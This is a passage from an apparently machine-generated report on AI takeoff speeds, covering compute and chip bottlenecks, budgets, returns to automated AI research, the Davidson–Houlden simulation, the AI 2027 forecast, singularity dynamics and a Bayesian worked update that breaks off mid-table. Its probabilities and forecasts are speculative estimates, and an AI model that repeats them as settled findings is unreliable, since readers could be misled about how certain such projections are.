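The delays come from having to make physical things. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but when sales double every year, making as many chips as the world already has takes about a year. Suppose AI designs a chip that is twice as good. A year later, the old chips still provide one unit of computing power and the new ones provide two, for a total of three. With the old design, the total would have been two, so doubling the quality of new chips gives the world only 50% more computing power after a year.

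AI will probably also take over chip research later than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice in companies that don't build AI, so AI developers have little data to train on. The experiments also need laboratories. Chip production comes last because it needs good robots.

In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, AI rapidly improves its software about a thousandfold and then runs out of easy gains. Progress then has to wait for better chips and more factories. In another, software never takes off by itself, and all three loops together start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. Progress eventually becomes extremely fast in that scenario too, because the physical limits are distant and AI finds ways to shorten the delays. Either path could lead to a medium-speed takeoff, or a gradual one if the factories take long enough.

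### Do budgets decide the outcome?

A large budget seems necessary to develop a leading model, but it isn't enough. In May 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counted only five companies that had been able to spend the billions of dollars required. Three of them had achieved little with the money. Meta, for example, had never produced a leading general-purpose model.

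The strongest evidence against the importance of large budgets comes from Anthropic. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do, and that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Transformer estimated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations in 2025 if OpenAI had kept making each model about 100 times larger than the last. Instead, OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's first stage of training than for GPT-4.5's.

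*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic has since said Kaplan's total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage that has produced many of the recent gains. A reply there points out that the claim covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest and strongest, such as Fable, may have used more.

Kaplan also compared models' loss after the first stage of training with how capable they ended up. A lower loss means a model predicts text better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures for OpenAI's models, with capability measured on Anthropic's internal capabilities index (AECI).

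| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to get ahead through much larger pretraining. The model had clearly the lowest loss of the four, but it scored 12 points below o3, which gained its advantage from reinforcement learning. The size of pretraining therefore did not decide which model scored higher.

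This is good evidence that the size of the final training run doesn't decide who leads, but weaker evidence about budgets as a whole, because finding better algorithms costs money too. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 25,000 chips for three months, going by the estimate for a run of 10^27. Even at $4 per chip per hour, that would cost about $220 million, or roughly 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in a single quarter. The rest went on serving customers, experiments, AI agents and everything else. Kaplan, too, calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

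Comparing countries gives a rough idea of how much extra computing power helps. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, based on the past relation between computing power and capability. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months, which is useful in a race but very expensive for the time gained.

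Budgets therefore seem to determine who can take part, and to give the richest a lead of some months. They explain less of the overall pace. In the crossing example, growth in spending accounted for about 45% of the speed, and the true share is lower if outsiders have overestimated the size of recent training runs, as Anthropic says. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress could keep speeding up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Such a takeoff might still last a few years, but chips would no longer determine its length.

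### Limits on buying more

Some of the limits have nothing to do with money. IRIB News' *کمبود ظرفیت پردازشی؛ توسعه هوش مصنوعی کند میشود؟* reports that Amazon planned to invest about $220 billion in 2026, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors even this wouldn't meet the year's demand for computing. He expected another shortfall in 2027.

Electricity is one reason. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and chips do 34% more work per unit of energy each year (Heffernan's figure), demand for power still grows almost 1.9-fold a year. A company that needs one gigawatt now, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need about 12 gigawatts in four years. A data centre can go up in a year or two, but power stations and grid connections often take longer.

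A shortage of memory or packaging can limit the supply of AI chips even where there is plenty of power. Each chip needs stacks of fast memory beside its processor, and a specialised factory has to join the two in one package. If either memory or packaging runs short, extra processors can't be used. This matters especially for AI agents that do research, because running agents depends heavily on memory.

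Capital is the limit that would stop spending halfway. The five big technology companies invested 2.3% of American GDP in the first nine months of 2026. If their investment kept more than doubling each year, it would reach about 10% of GDP in 2028 and 20% in 2029, which is hard to imagine unless AI had already made the economy much larger. Funding is already strained. Understanding AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now invest more than their operations bring in, which Google had never done in its 22 years as a public company. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but got $11 billion.

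However, the industry's revenue has been growing 4.2-fold a year, faster than its investment. If that continues, customers can pay for much of the spending that investors won't fund. Even so, spending is unlikely to keep growing at its present rate through a takeoff of four or five years.

### How many firms stay in front

High costs keep most companies out of the race. Among those that can afford to compete, a medium-speed takeoff should leave several fairly close together, because a company with half the leader's computing power is only about three months behind.

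Followers can also save money by copying. ChinaTalk reports Epoch's estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, around half the lag expected from the difference in computing power. Distillation, training a model on the output of a better one, probably explains most of why the lag is shorter than expected. Chinese labs can also wait for American ones to show which methods work, and buy the same training data later for much less.

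Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so people with small budgets soon get the same abilities. Epoch had one of these models, GLM 5.3, write attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, which it did without human help for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, November 11).

The leaders could make copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users, and early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect from Anthropic by 90% to 99%, though Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around it. Companies can also keep their best models to themselves for months. If copying stopped altogether, Chinese developers' lag might grow to 13 or 14 months.

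How much a lag matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts three years, a follower seven months behind reaches human level when the leader still has 29 months to go. If it lasts eight months, the leader is by then one month from the end. The seven-month lag could also become a much larger gap in ability if the leader's AI researchers sped up its progress, since 16 times as many chips can run 16 times as many AI researchers.

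Who else gains influence depends on where the bottleneck is. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A takeoff that needed only better software would therefore probably happen in the United States. If it also needed better chips, Davidson and colleagues expect Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to have influence, because their companies make the chips and the equipment. If it needed vast numbers of new factories, China and the Gulf states might gain influence, since they can build quickly and with fewer rules.

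## The very fast regime and self-improvement in software

In a very fast takeoff, AI rapidly improves its own software without needing new chips or factories. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the printed version of the 1965 argument, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good meant a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines.

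In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much extra thinking an AI gains when it uses some of its thinking to improve itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicist Enrico Fermi to shut it down after 28 minutes. The doubling took that long only because 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. Without the delay, the same ratio would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as how much each cycle adds.

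Yudkowsky expected AI to improve itself with very little delay, because it could rewrite its own code or get more computers without building a chip factory. His main evidence was that evolution didn't need ten times as long for each successive improvement in our ancestors' brains. People also could never use the gains from farming or science to make their neurons faster, as an AI could in effect do. This evidence is suggestive, but Yudkowsky admits that the record is hard to quantify. Machine learning has also needed rapidly growing research effort to keep up its pace.

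Good's argument started from a machine that already outclassed everyone, but the present one needs only AI that can replace the staff of an AI company. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI is on track to take over most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and that this could compress years of progress into months. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidson and Eth are also co-authors, so the paper isn't independent of Forethought's work.

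The argument has five premises:

1. AI can do all of AI research, including deciding what to study.
2. A company can run a huge number of AI researchers at once, each thinking faster than a person.
3. Returns to research stay high enough for progress to speed up.
4. A fixed stock of chips doesn't hold the research back.
5. Software can improve a very long way before it reaches its limits.

If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. But they aren't independent. For example, an AI with excellent research judgement would also waste fewer chips.

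### Can AI do all the research?

The evidence so far is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed, at least in some situations. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

Any work that AI can't speed up limits the pace of the whole, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, the research behind the AI 2027 scenario, reply that better decisions can make up for slow steps. Suppose a team spends half its time choosing experiments and half carrying them out. By Amdahl's law, AI that only speeds up the choosing can at most double the pace. But if the AI picks experiments that teach the team five times as much, progress is at least five times as fast, even though each experiment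 takes as long as before.

The reply works only if AI becomes very good at research judgement, the area where Epoch's staff test found models weakest. Judgement also matters a great deal to the speed of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median. The median answer was about six times faster, with judgement alone accounting for a factor of about three. But judgement is hard to train, because it may take months to find out whether a research plan was good.

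An explosion may not require AI to do all of the research. In GovAI's model, one is possible even though people always do a share of it.

### The data bottleneck

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* raises a different objection, that AI can't learn some research skills because nobody has recorded the necessary data. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, points out that much of what experts know exists only in their heads, or depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their job aloud, Reed thinks AI developers would need months of recordings just to begin, and that the first attempt to train on them would fail. Many small delays like this could add several years to a takeoff.

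Peter McIntyre runs a company that builds practice environments in which AI models learn by trial and error. He told Transformer that this work depends heavily on scarce human experts. To train a model to resist hidden malicious instructions, for instance, he needs people who are very good at writing such attacks.

Davidson replies that people show it is possible to learn from much less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice self-driving cars needed. If AI researchers found a similarly efficient way to learn, they could use it in law or medicine without starting over. But this assumes that AI can find the new method before it has the missing data, and Reed thinks an automated researcher would be bad at inventing new approaches to learning.

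A shortage of data seems less likely to slow AI research than most other work, because an agent can produce its own data by changing a training program, running it and checking whether the result is better. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where feedback from the real world is slower, noisier and more expensive. A data shortage would therefore probably lead to an AI that is far better than people at software and mathematics but ordinary at many other jobs. That might still be enough to sustain self-improvement in software.

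### Millions of researchers and a fixed stock of chips

The claim about numbers of researchers is probably the safest of the five. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of research tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. It would have to turn away all its customers to run that many, and expert-level AI may need much more computation than today's models. But even if each researcher needed a hundred times as much computation, OpenAI could run 200,000 of them, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ.

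Whether so many researchers would make progress accelerate depends on r. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, and calculate that progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. In their calculation, software efficiency first doubles in four and a half months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or 17 months, software is about 500 times as efficient. A takeoff at this pace could easily last more than a year, so a very fast one needs either higher returns or a large jump in speed when AI takes over the research.

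The estimates of r may also be too high, since they come from years when companies were adding chips quickly. The AI researcher François Chollet is among the critics who think diminishing returns or other constraints will prevent an explosion, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

Experiments are the most obvious use of chips that extra researchers can't replace. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In its basic model, research labour substitutes well for computing power, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion. But if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the same data imply that a shortage would stop one.

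Many careful AIs working as researchers could still get more out of each chip. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that even medium-sized experiments at AI companies often run overnight with nobody watching. AIs could look for bugs beforehand, watch every run and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. They could also test more ideas on small models. Researchers already predict how large models will perform from much smaller ones, but nobody knows how far that will work for entirely new designs.

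Training runs, which can take three months or more, also cause delay. A company can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its first stage of training, or by using some of its efficiency gains to shorten runs. Forethought tested the second option in its simulation by halving the training time whenever the pace of software progress doubled. With typical inputs, the shorter runs used up about one in every six doublings of efficiency, and the results hardly changed. However, the simulation lets training time keep shrinking, while real training runs must have some minimum length.

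### How far software could improve

Forethought's estimate of the limits to software efficiency starts from the human brain. A person's learning up to adulthood takes roughly 10^24 operations. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 operations, so software would have to become 10,000 times as efficient to match the brain. They allow for a factor of anywhere from 100 to a million.

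Davidson and Houlden then list ways in which AI might learn more efficiently than a brain. People die long before they have learned as much as a brain of that size could hold, and removing this limit might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and a better learning method 3 to 30. Multiplying these and several similar guesses gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They lower the top of the range to 10, because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and the brain puts the limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

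These gains would be far larger than any on record. The paper cites an Epoch estimate that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell about a hundredfold in three years, and Epoch found no example of a much larger gain. But this estimate measures how much less computation researchers need to reproduce an old ability. The gains that matter here are new abilities from the same amount of computation, and there may be more room for those. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two critics of the idea, doubt that an explosion would exceed a tenfold gain in efficiency. Neither side has a good way to check, since nobody has seen software near its limits.

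### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long AI would take to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence if companies couldn't increase the computing power used for training. They divide the path into three steps and guess how long each would take people without AI's help, then how much AI would speed up the work.

The path begins with a superhuman coder, which does all the coding in AI research at 30 times the speed of the best human coder. The company can run 30 copies for every human researcher it has. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole job of AI research, including judgement. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice that human's lead over the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals in every kind of mental work.

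| Milestone | Speed of software progress, compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

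The speed-up grows during each step. AI does 19 years of human work in about three and a half months, as its speed rises from 25 to 250 times the human rate. It does the next 95 years of work in two months. In total, AI does about 118 years of human research in roughly ten months.

To get the coder's speed-up of 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times as fast, while waiting for experiments and thinking about the results take as long as before. They then multiply their guesses for four gains that fast coding makes possible: a factor of 1.5 to 3 from giving all the chips to one urgent project at a time, 1.2 to 2 from running smaller experiments, 1.2 to 2 from wasting less computation, and 1.1 to 1.5 from testing more in each experiment. They subtract a little because identical copies have the same blind spots. The result is about 5.8, which they lower to 5.

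For the superhuman AI researcher, the same method gives a speed-up of 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and relied on surveys instead. If everyone at a company worked 30 times as fast, they would have a thirtieth as many chips for each hour of thought, so the estimated gain is only about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers triples that, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5. Shared blind spots roughly halve the total, leaving 26. A separate survey of five current and former employees of AI companies leads to 24, so they chose 25.

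The last two speed-up estimates extend the survey results on judgement. Going from median to best judgement makes research about 3.25 times as fast. The superintelligent researcher is two such gaps further on, so the earlier speed-up of 25 is multiplied by about 10, giving roughly 250. The estimated speed-up for superintelligence is another 8 times larger, after allowing for diminishing returns.

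The 19 years come from a similar extension. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes ten years' worth of research to build AI that matches the median researcher, and five more to build a superhuman AI researcher. Those five years raise the total by half, to 15. The next gap is twice as wide, so the total must rise by half two more times, to about 34 years, which is 19 more. If the first gap took ten years instead of five, the next would take 60.

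The forecast depends heavily on a few guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland based their estimate of how chips limit research largely on a poll of six AI safety researchers, then made the median answer more pessimistic. They also took their number for the coder from a method they reject for the superhuman researcher, which is a little worrying. Professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch expected the first step to take nearly seven months and the second a year, compared with about four months for each in the original forecast.

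Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they replaced their model and added a warning that the old forecast relies heavily on intuition. Even the median forecast is near this report's boundary between very fast and medium-speed takeoff, with superintelligence arriving nine months after the superhuman researcher but 13 months after the superhuman coder.

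### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden use fewer steps. They imagine AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally good copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and ask how much progress follows if the number of chips stays the same. Three uncertain quantities mostly determine the answer:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
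| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The median initial speed-up of 8 is lower than most of the estimates they collected. Surveys of researchers suggested 10, 21 or 28, depending on the question, and a simple economic model gave 15. They chose a lower figure because earlier AI would already have made many of the easiest improvements.

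They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. Each run draws a value for each quantity and for how much researchers get in each other's way, then calculates how long each successive doubling of software takes until software reaches its limit. The share of runs with a given result is the estimated probability of that result.

| Total AI progress, at the 2020–2024 pace | Within one year | Within four months |
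|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

A year of progress here means a tenfold increase in effective compute, counting what companies gained from both extra chips and better software. Three years of progress is therefore a thousandfold increase, roughly the advance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT or from ChatGPT to o3. Davidson and Houlden expect that an increase of this size, starting from AI that already matches top researchers, would produce AI much more capable than people in many fields. That would count as a very fast takeoff, if they are right about how much ability a thousandfold increase adds.

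The AI 2027 forecast is more extreme. Davidson and Houlden calculate that their own distribution gives only about a 20% chance of progress faster than AI 2027's median scenario.

Critics have objected that the ranges are too narrow for quantities that nobody knows. They see no reason to cap the gain from a better learning method than the brain's at 30 times, when the laws of physics hardly rule out 300 or 3 million. Davidson has accepted that the limits are more uncertain than the simulation allows. When he raised the top of the range by six orders of magnitude, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years' progress barely changed.

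The 20% figure is therefore much less reliable than the 60%. In 40% of the original simulation's runs, the limit was less than ten years of progress away, so ten years of progress was impossible whatever the other inputs were. The range may also start too high, since Erdil and Barnett's view that the explosion would end within a tenfold gain falls below it.

Both figures also apply only if AI can already do all AI research and the company never pauses to check whether its new models are safe. If those conditions have a 50% chance of holding, the overall probability of this kind of explosion is nearer 30% than 60%. However, the simulation leaves out growth in chips, which would make progress faster.

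### What "singularity" can mean

When r is above 1, the simple feedback equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, researchers improve AI in rounds, each of which takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date, so AI's capability can't become infinite by then, however much each round adds.

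Ord illustrates the point with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if every doubling must take at least a month, the sixth and all later doublings take a month each. There is then no singularity, but computers still become about 4,000 times faster every year.

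Growth can also speed up forever without a singularity. If some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continues, it will outgrow any exponential but still be finite on every future date. So rising growth rates are not evidence that a singularity is coming.

In the rough sequence Ord expects, progress is at first exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, the generation time shrinks and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster, and it finally levels off near some ceiling. The design of today's chips, the limits of neural networks or a lack of training data could set that ceiling below the highest intelligence that physics allows.

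A measure of AI performance can reach infinity without anything very strange happening. An AI that gets 90% of its tasks right makes one mistake every ten tasks on average. At 99% it makes one every hundred, and at 100% it never makes one, so the number of tasks between mistakes is infinite. But the AI has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way. An AI with an infinite time horizon could still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas.

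### What a takeoff of days or hours would need

Yudkowsky wrote that reaching superintelligence might take "months or years, or days or seconds". Davidson and Houlden's estimates fall to days only with extreme inputs. With the highest initial speed-up they allow, software efficiency doubles about every three days, and ten doublings at that pace take four weeks. Setting the other inputs to their most explosive values shortens this to about ten days. Neither forecast includes anything that would produce a takeoff within hours.

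A single missing insight might cause a very fast takeoff. Yudkowsky suggested that a breakthrough might let an AI understand and redesign much more of its own thinking. Suppose one idea closed the whole 10,000-fold gap in learning efficiency between AI and the brain. A company could use a hundredfold of that gain to cut a three-month training run to 22 hours and the other hundredfold to make the new model more capable, making two years' worth of progress in a day.

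AI Impacts' finding that large leaps are very rare in technology counts against this. The way AI has developed also counts against it, but less strongly. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to improve explosively, with only a narrow range between the two. During 2026, leading models did a growing share of the work on their successors without stalling or improving explosively. People still did much of the work, so this isn't a clean test of his prediction, but the range looks wider than he expected.

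Unused hardware is another possible cause. If the world had large numbers of idle chips when AI learned to improve itself, the AI could spread to them at once. Chips are scarce now, and few sit idle. But a company could still move chips from other uses to AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that 5% of a company's computing power runs AI researchers, so using all of it for them would multiply their number by 20. The company could do this only once, and it would have no chips left for experiments or training.

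The two causes could also work together. If an insight made AI 10,000 times cheaper to run, chips that were already fully occupied could suddenly run 10,000 times as many AI researchers. The next improvement would still take time to find and test. Ord notes that some feedback loops can take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the program that gives it tools and instructions. But he expects the gains from this to run out soon if the model itself doesn't change. A takeoff of hours would need a loop that is nearly as quick and also improves the model.

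## What each regime predicts and which observations tell them apart

A takeoff that lasted eight months could be over before most statistics about it came out. To learn its speed in time to respond, people have to look at the years before it, when AI does part of the research and humans do the rest.

The predictions below follow from the three mechanisms. They are rough, and they assume that each regime has its usual driver.

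| Observation | Gradual | Medium-speed | Very fast | When the signal appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed-up and its trend | Small, and levels off while people still do the hard parts | Rises with spending on AI labour and chips | Perhaps eightfold once AI does all the research, then rising | Before takeoff, but only in companies' own estimates |
| Progress per unit of compute | Improves at about the old rate | Improves faster while research budgets grow | Keeps improving faster on a fixed stock of chips | Months after each model, if the company discloses its computing |
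| Share of research done without people | Rises over many years | High for coding and running experiments, lower for choosing them | Close to all of it, including the choice of what to study | Partial shares early, full automation only around the start of takeoff |
| AI revenue before superhuman AI | Trillions of dollars a year | Enough to pay for most of the chips | Almost any amount | Every quarter, years ahead |
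| Gap between internal and public models | Short, because companies need the sales | Some months | Grows, because the best model is worth more as a researcher | Usually after release |
| Gap between leaders and followers | Small and steady | Some months, depending on chips | Similar in months at first, but much wider in ability | When the follower's model comes out |
| Time between doublings of software efficiency | Steady or lengthening | Steady while spending grows, longer when it stops | Shorter each time | After several doublings |

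### Telling medium-speed from very fast

While companies keep buying chips, a medium-speed takeoff and a very fast one can look much the same from outside. The difference is clearest when the number of chips stops growing, because progress then slows in a medium-speed takeoff but keeps accelerating in a very fast one.

To measure how much AI progress depends on staff and computing power without waiting for a chip shortage, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams random amounts of each and compare the results, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or twice as many of both.

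The answers would be hard to interpret. Under the earlier formula with equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises research output by 33% if labour and chips are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5), by 41% if σ = 1, and by 50% if they are perfect substitutes. Few managers could tell these apart by intuition. With a hundred times as many researchers, output would roughly double in the first case, rise tenfold in the second and rise fiftyfold in the third. An increase that large would distinguish the three cases, but no manager has experienced one. Companies may soon come closer, since OpenAI's agents did 11 times as much work in October as in May.

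### Evidence that every regime predicts

An observation favours one regime over another only if it was more likely under that regime. Benchmark scores would rise under all three, because AI has to reach human level before any takeoff can start. Rising scores are therefore very weak evidence about takeoff speed, and only the shape of the rise could help tell the regimes apart.

A high share of code written by AI is almost as uninformative. Code is easy to check and AI companies are keen to automate it, so the share should be high even if people go on choosing the experiments for another ten years. The share also overstates how much AI helps. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) lists reasons why twice as much code may not mean twice as much research. AI might write longer code for the same job, or code of little value that nobody would have written before. Researchers might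 also produce code they don't need because making it with AI is fun.

Productivity surveys come closer to measuring what matters, but it is often unclear what people mean by their answers. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, gave a fourfold productivity gain. One reading, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose the AI if its technical staff could all instead do four hours of work in every hour. Someone who says "about four times" in a quick poll may not mean anything that strong. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the survey was small and people answer such questions badly.

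Benchmarks mostly test software engineering, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining them with measures of how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how much of its research budget goes on computing rather than staff. If AI were replacing researchers, the computing share should rise while the number of researchers levelled off. A rising computing share alone could just mean bigger experiments.

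### Revenue as evidence

A gradual takeoff requires AI to earn trillions of dollars a year before it becomes superhuman, so much lower revenue at that point would rule it out. Revenue in the trillions would be weaker evidence against a very fast takeoff, which could happen at either level.

Suppose a forecaster who expects a very fast takeoff thinks AI industry revenue just beforehand is equally likely to fall in any of the four tenfold bands between $1 billion and $10 trillion. Revenue is now well past $100 billion with no takeoff, which rules out half of those possibilities. It rules out none for a forecaster who always expected a gradual takeoff with revenue in the trillions, so the odds in favour of the gradual view double.

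However, many people who expect a very fast takeoff never made a prediction like this. They could say it was always obvious that software would earn hundreds of billions from translation, customer service and coding, and that this is irrelevant to self-improvement. For them, revenue is weak evidence until it reaches trillions. This seems fair if they say beforehand how much revenue would change their minds.

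Low AI revenue could be evidence for a very fast takeoff only if AI were about to match skilled people. By then, there might be little time to act on that evidence.

### Why an early acceleration is ambiguous

Software efficiency grows hyperbolically when r is above 1 and exponentially when r equals 1, but the two curves are almost identical at first.

Suppose AI takes over research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and software efficiency doubles in the first four months. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that gaining one point on Epoch's capabilities index takes about 15% more efficiency, so we can convert differences in efficiency into index points.

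| Months | Efficiency with r = 1 | Efficiency with r = 1.2 | Difference on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 times | 2.9 times | 0.2 points |
| 12 | 8 times | 11 times | 2 points |
| 18 | 23 times | 58 times | 7 points |
| 24 | 64 times | 590 times | 16 points |

Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 points in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. The two curves differ by much less than that range after a year and by about its width after 18 months. By then, the hyperbola is only seven months from a thousandfold gain.

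Combining results from many models makes the trend clearer, but false alarms are common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its method on simulated data in which the speed of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulated histories that had none. Even if it caught every real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6 (1/0.38). Hyperbolic growth is harder to detect than a sudden doubling because it speeds up gradually.

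Better data on the curve still wouldn't show what caused it. Some improvements can happen only once. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses half of a chip's capacity, which AI can make at most twice as fast. If AI found most of the available gains of this kind in one summer, progress would look like the start of a feedback loop, but few would be left by winter.

Mythos Preview raised this problem in practice, because it seemed to represent six months of progress in two. Todd considers four explanations, each of which implies something different about later models:

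- It was a fluke, and later models would return to the old trend.
- Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training compute, and couldn't keep making increases of that size.
- Models had learned general skills for planning and correcting mistakes, so progress on long tasks would go on accelerating.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were improving models three times as fast.

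Todd thinks the first two are the most plausible. He rejects the last because the productivity gains are too small to explain a threefold acceleration. He estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive speeds up AI progress only about 1.2-fold, because research also needs chips. Anthropic estimates that even a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace.

This comparison is more useful than curve-fitting because a feedback loop can speed up AI progress only by speeding up research. If the rate of progress doubles and AI's help with research accounts for only a fifth of the increase, most of the acceleration has some other cause.

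An acceleration may also be narrow, since the feedback loop needs only the abilities that help AI find better algorithms. Scores in coding and mathematics would then rise sharply, while scores on ordinary office work kept improving at the old rate. By this report's definition, a very fast takeoff would require broader abilities to accelerate too.

### A worked update

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change someone's mind. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

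Suppose a leading company's models improve twice as fast this year as last year, while its training compute grows at the same rate as before. **All the starting probabilities and likelihoods below are invented for illustration.**

| Regime | Starting probability | Chance of the observation | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 30% | 10% | 11% |
| Medium-speed | 45% | 25% | 42% |
| Very fast | 25% | 50% | 47% |

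For the very fast regime, the product is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. The products for the other two regimes are 0.03 and 0.1125, so the total is 0.2675. The very fast regime's share of that total is 0.125 / 0.2675, or about 47%.

The observation has only a 50% chance of occurring even in the very fast regime, because the acceleration might not start until AI can do nearly all the research. It could also occur in the gradual regime, because AI could speed up research for a while before the parts that still need people prevent further acceleration.

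These likelihoods leave out causes unrelated to the takeoff regime. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that a new training method will double the pace this year, whichever regime is true. The chance of seeing the observation in the gradual regime is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37%, and the chances in the other two regimes rise in the same way.

| Regime | Starting probability | Chance of the observation, with a possible new method | Updated probability |
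|---|---|---|---|
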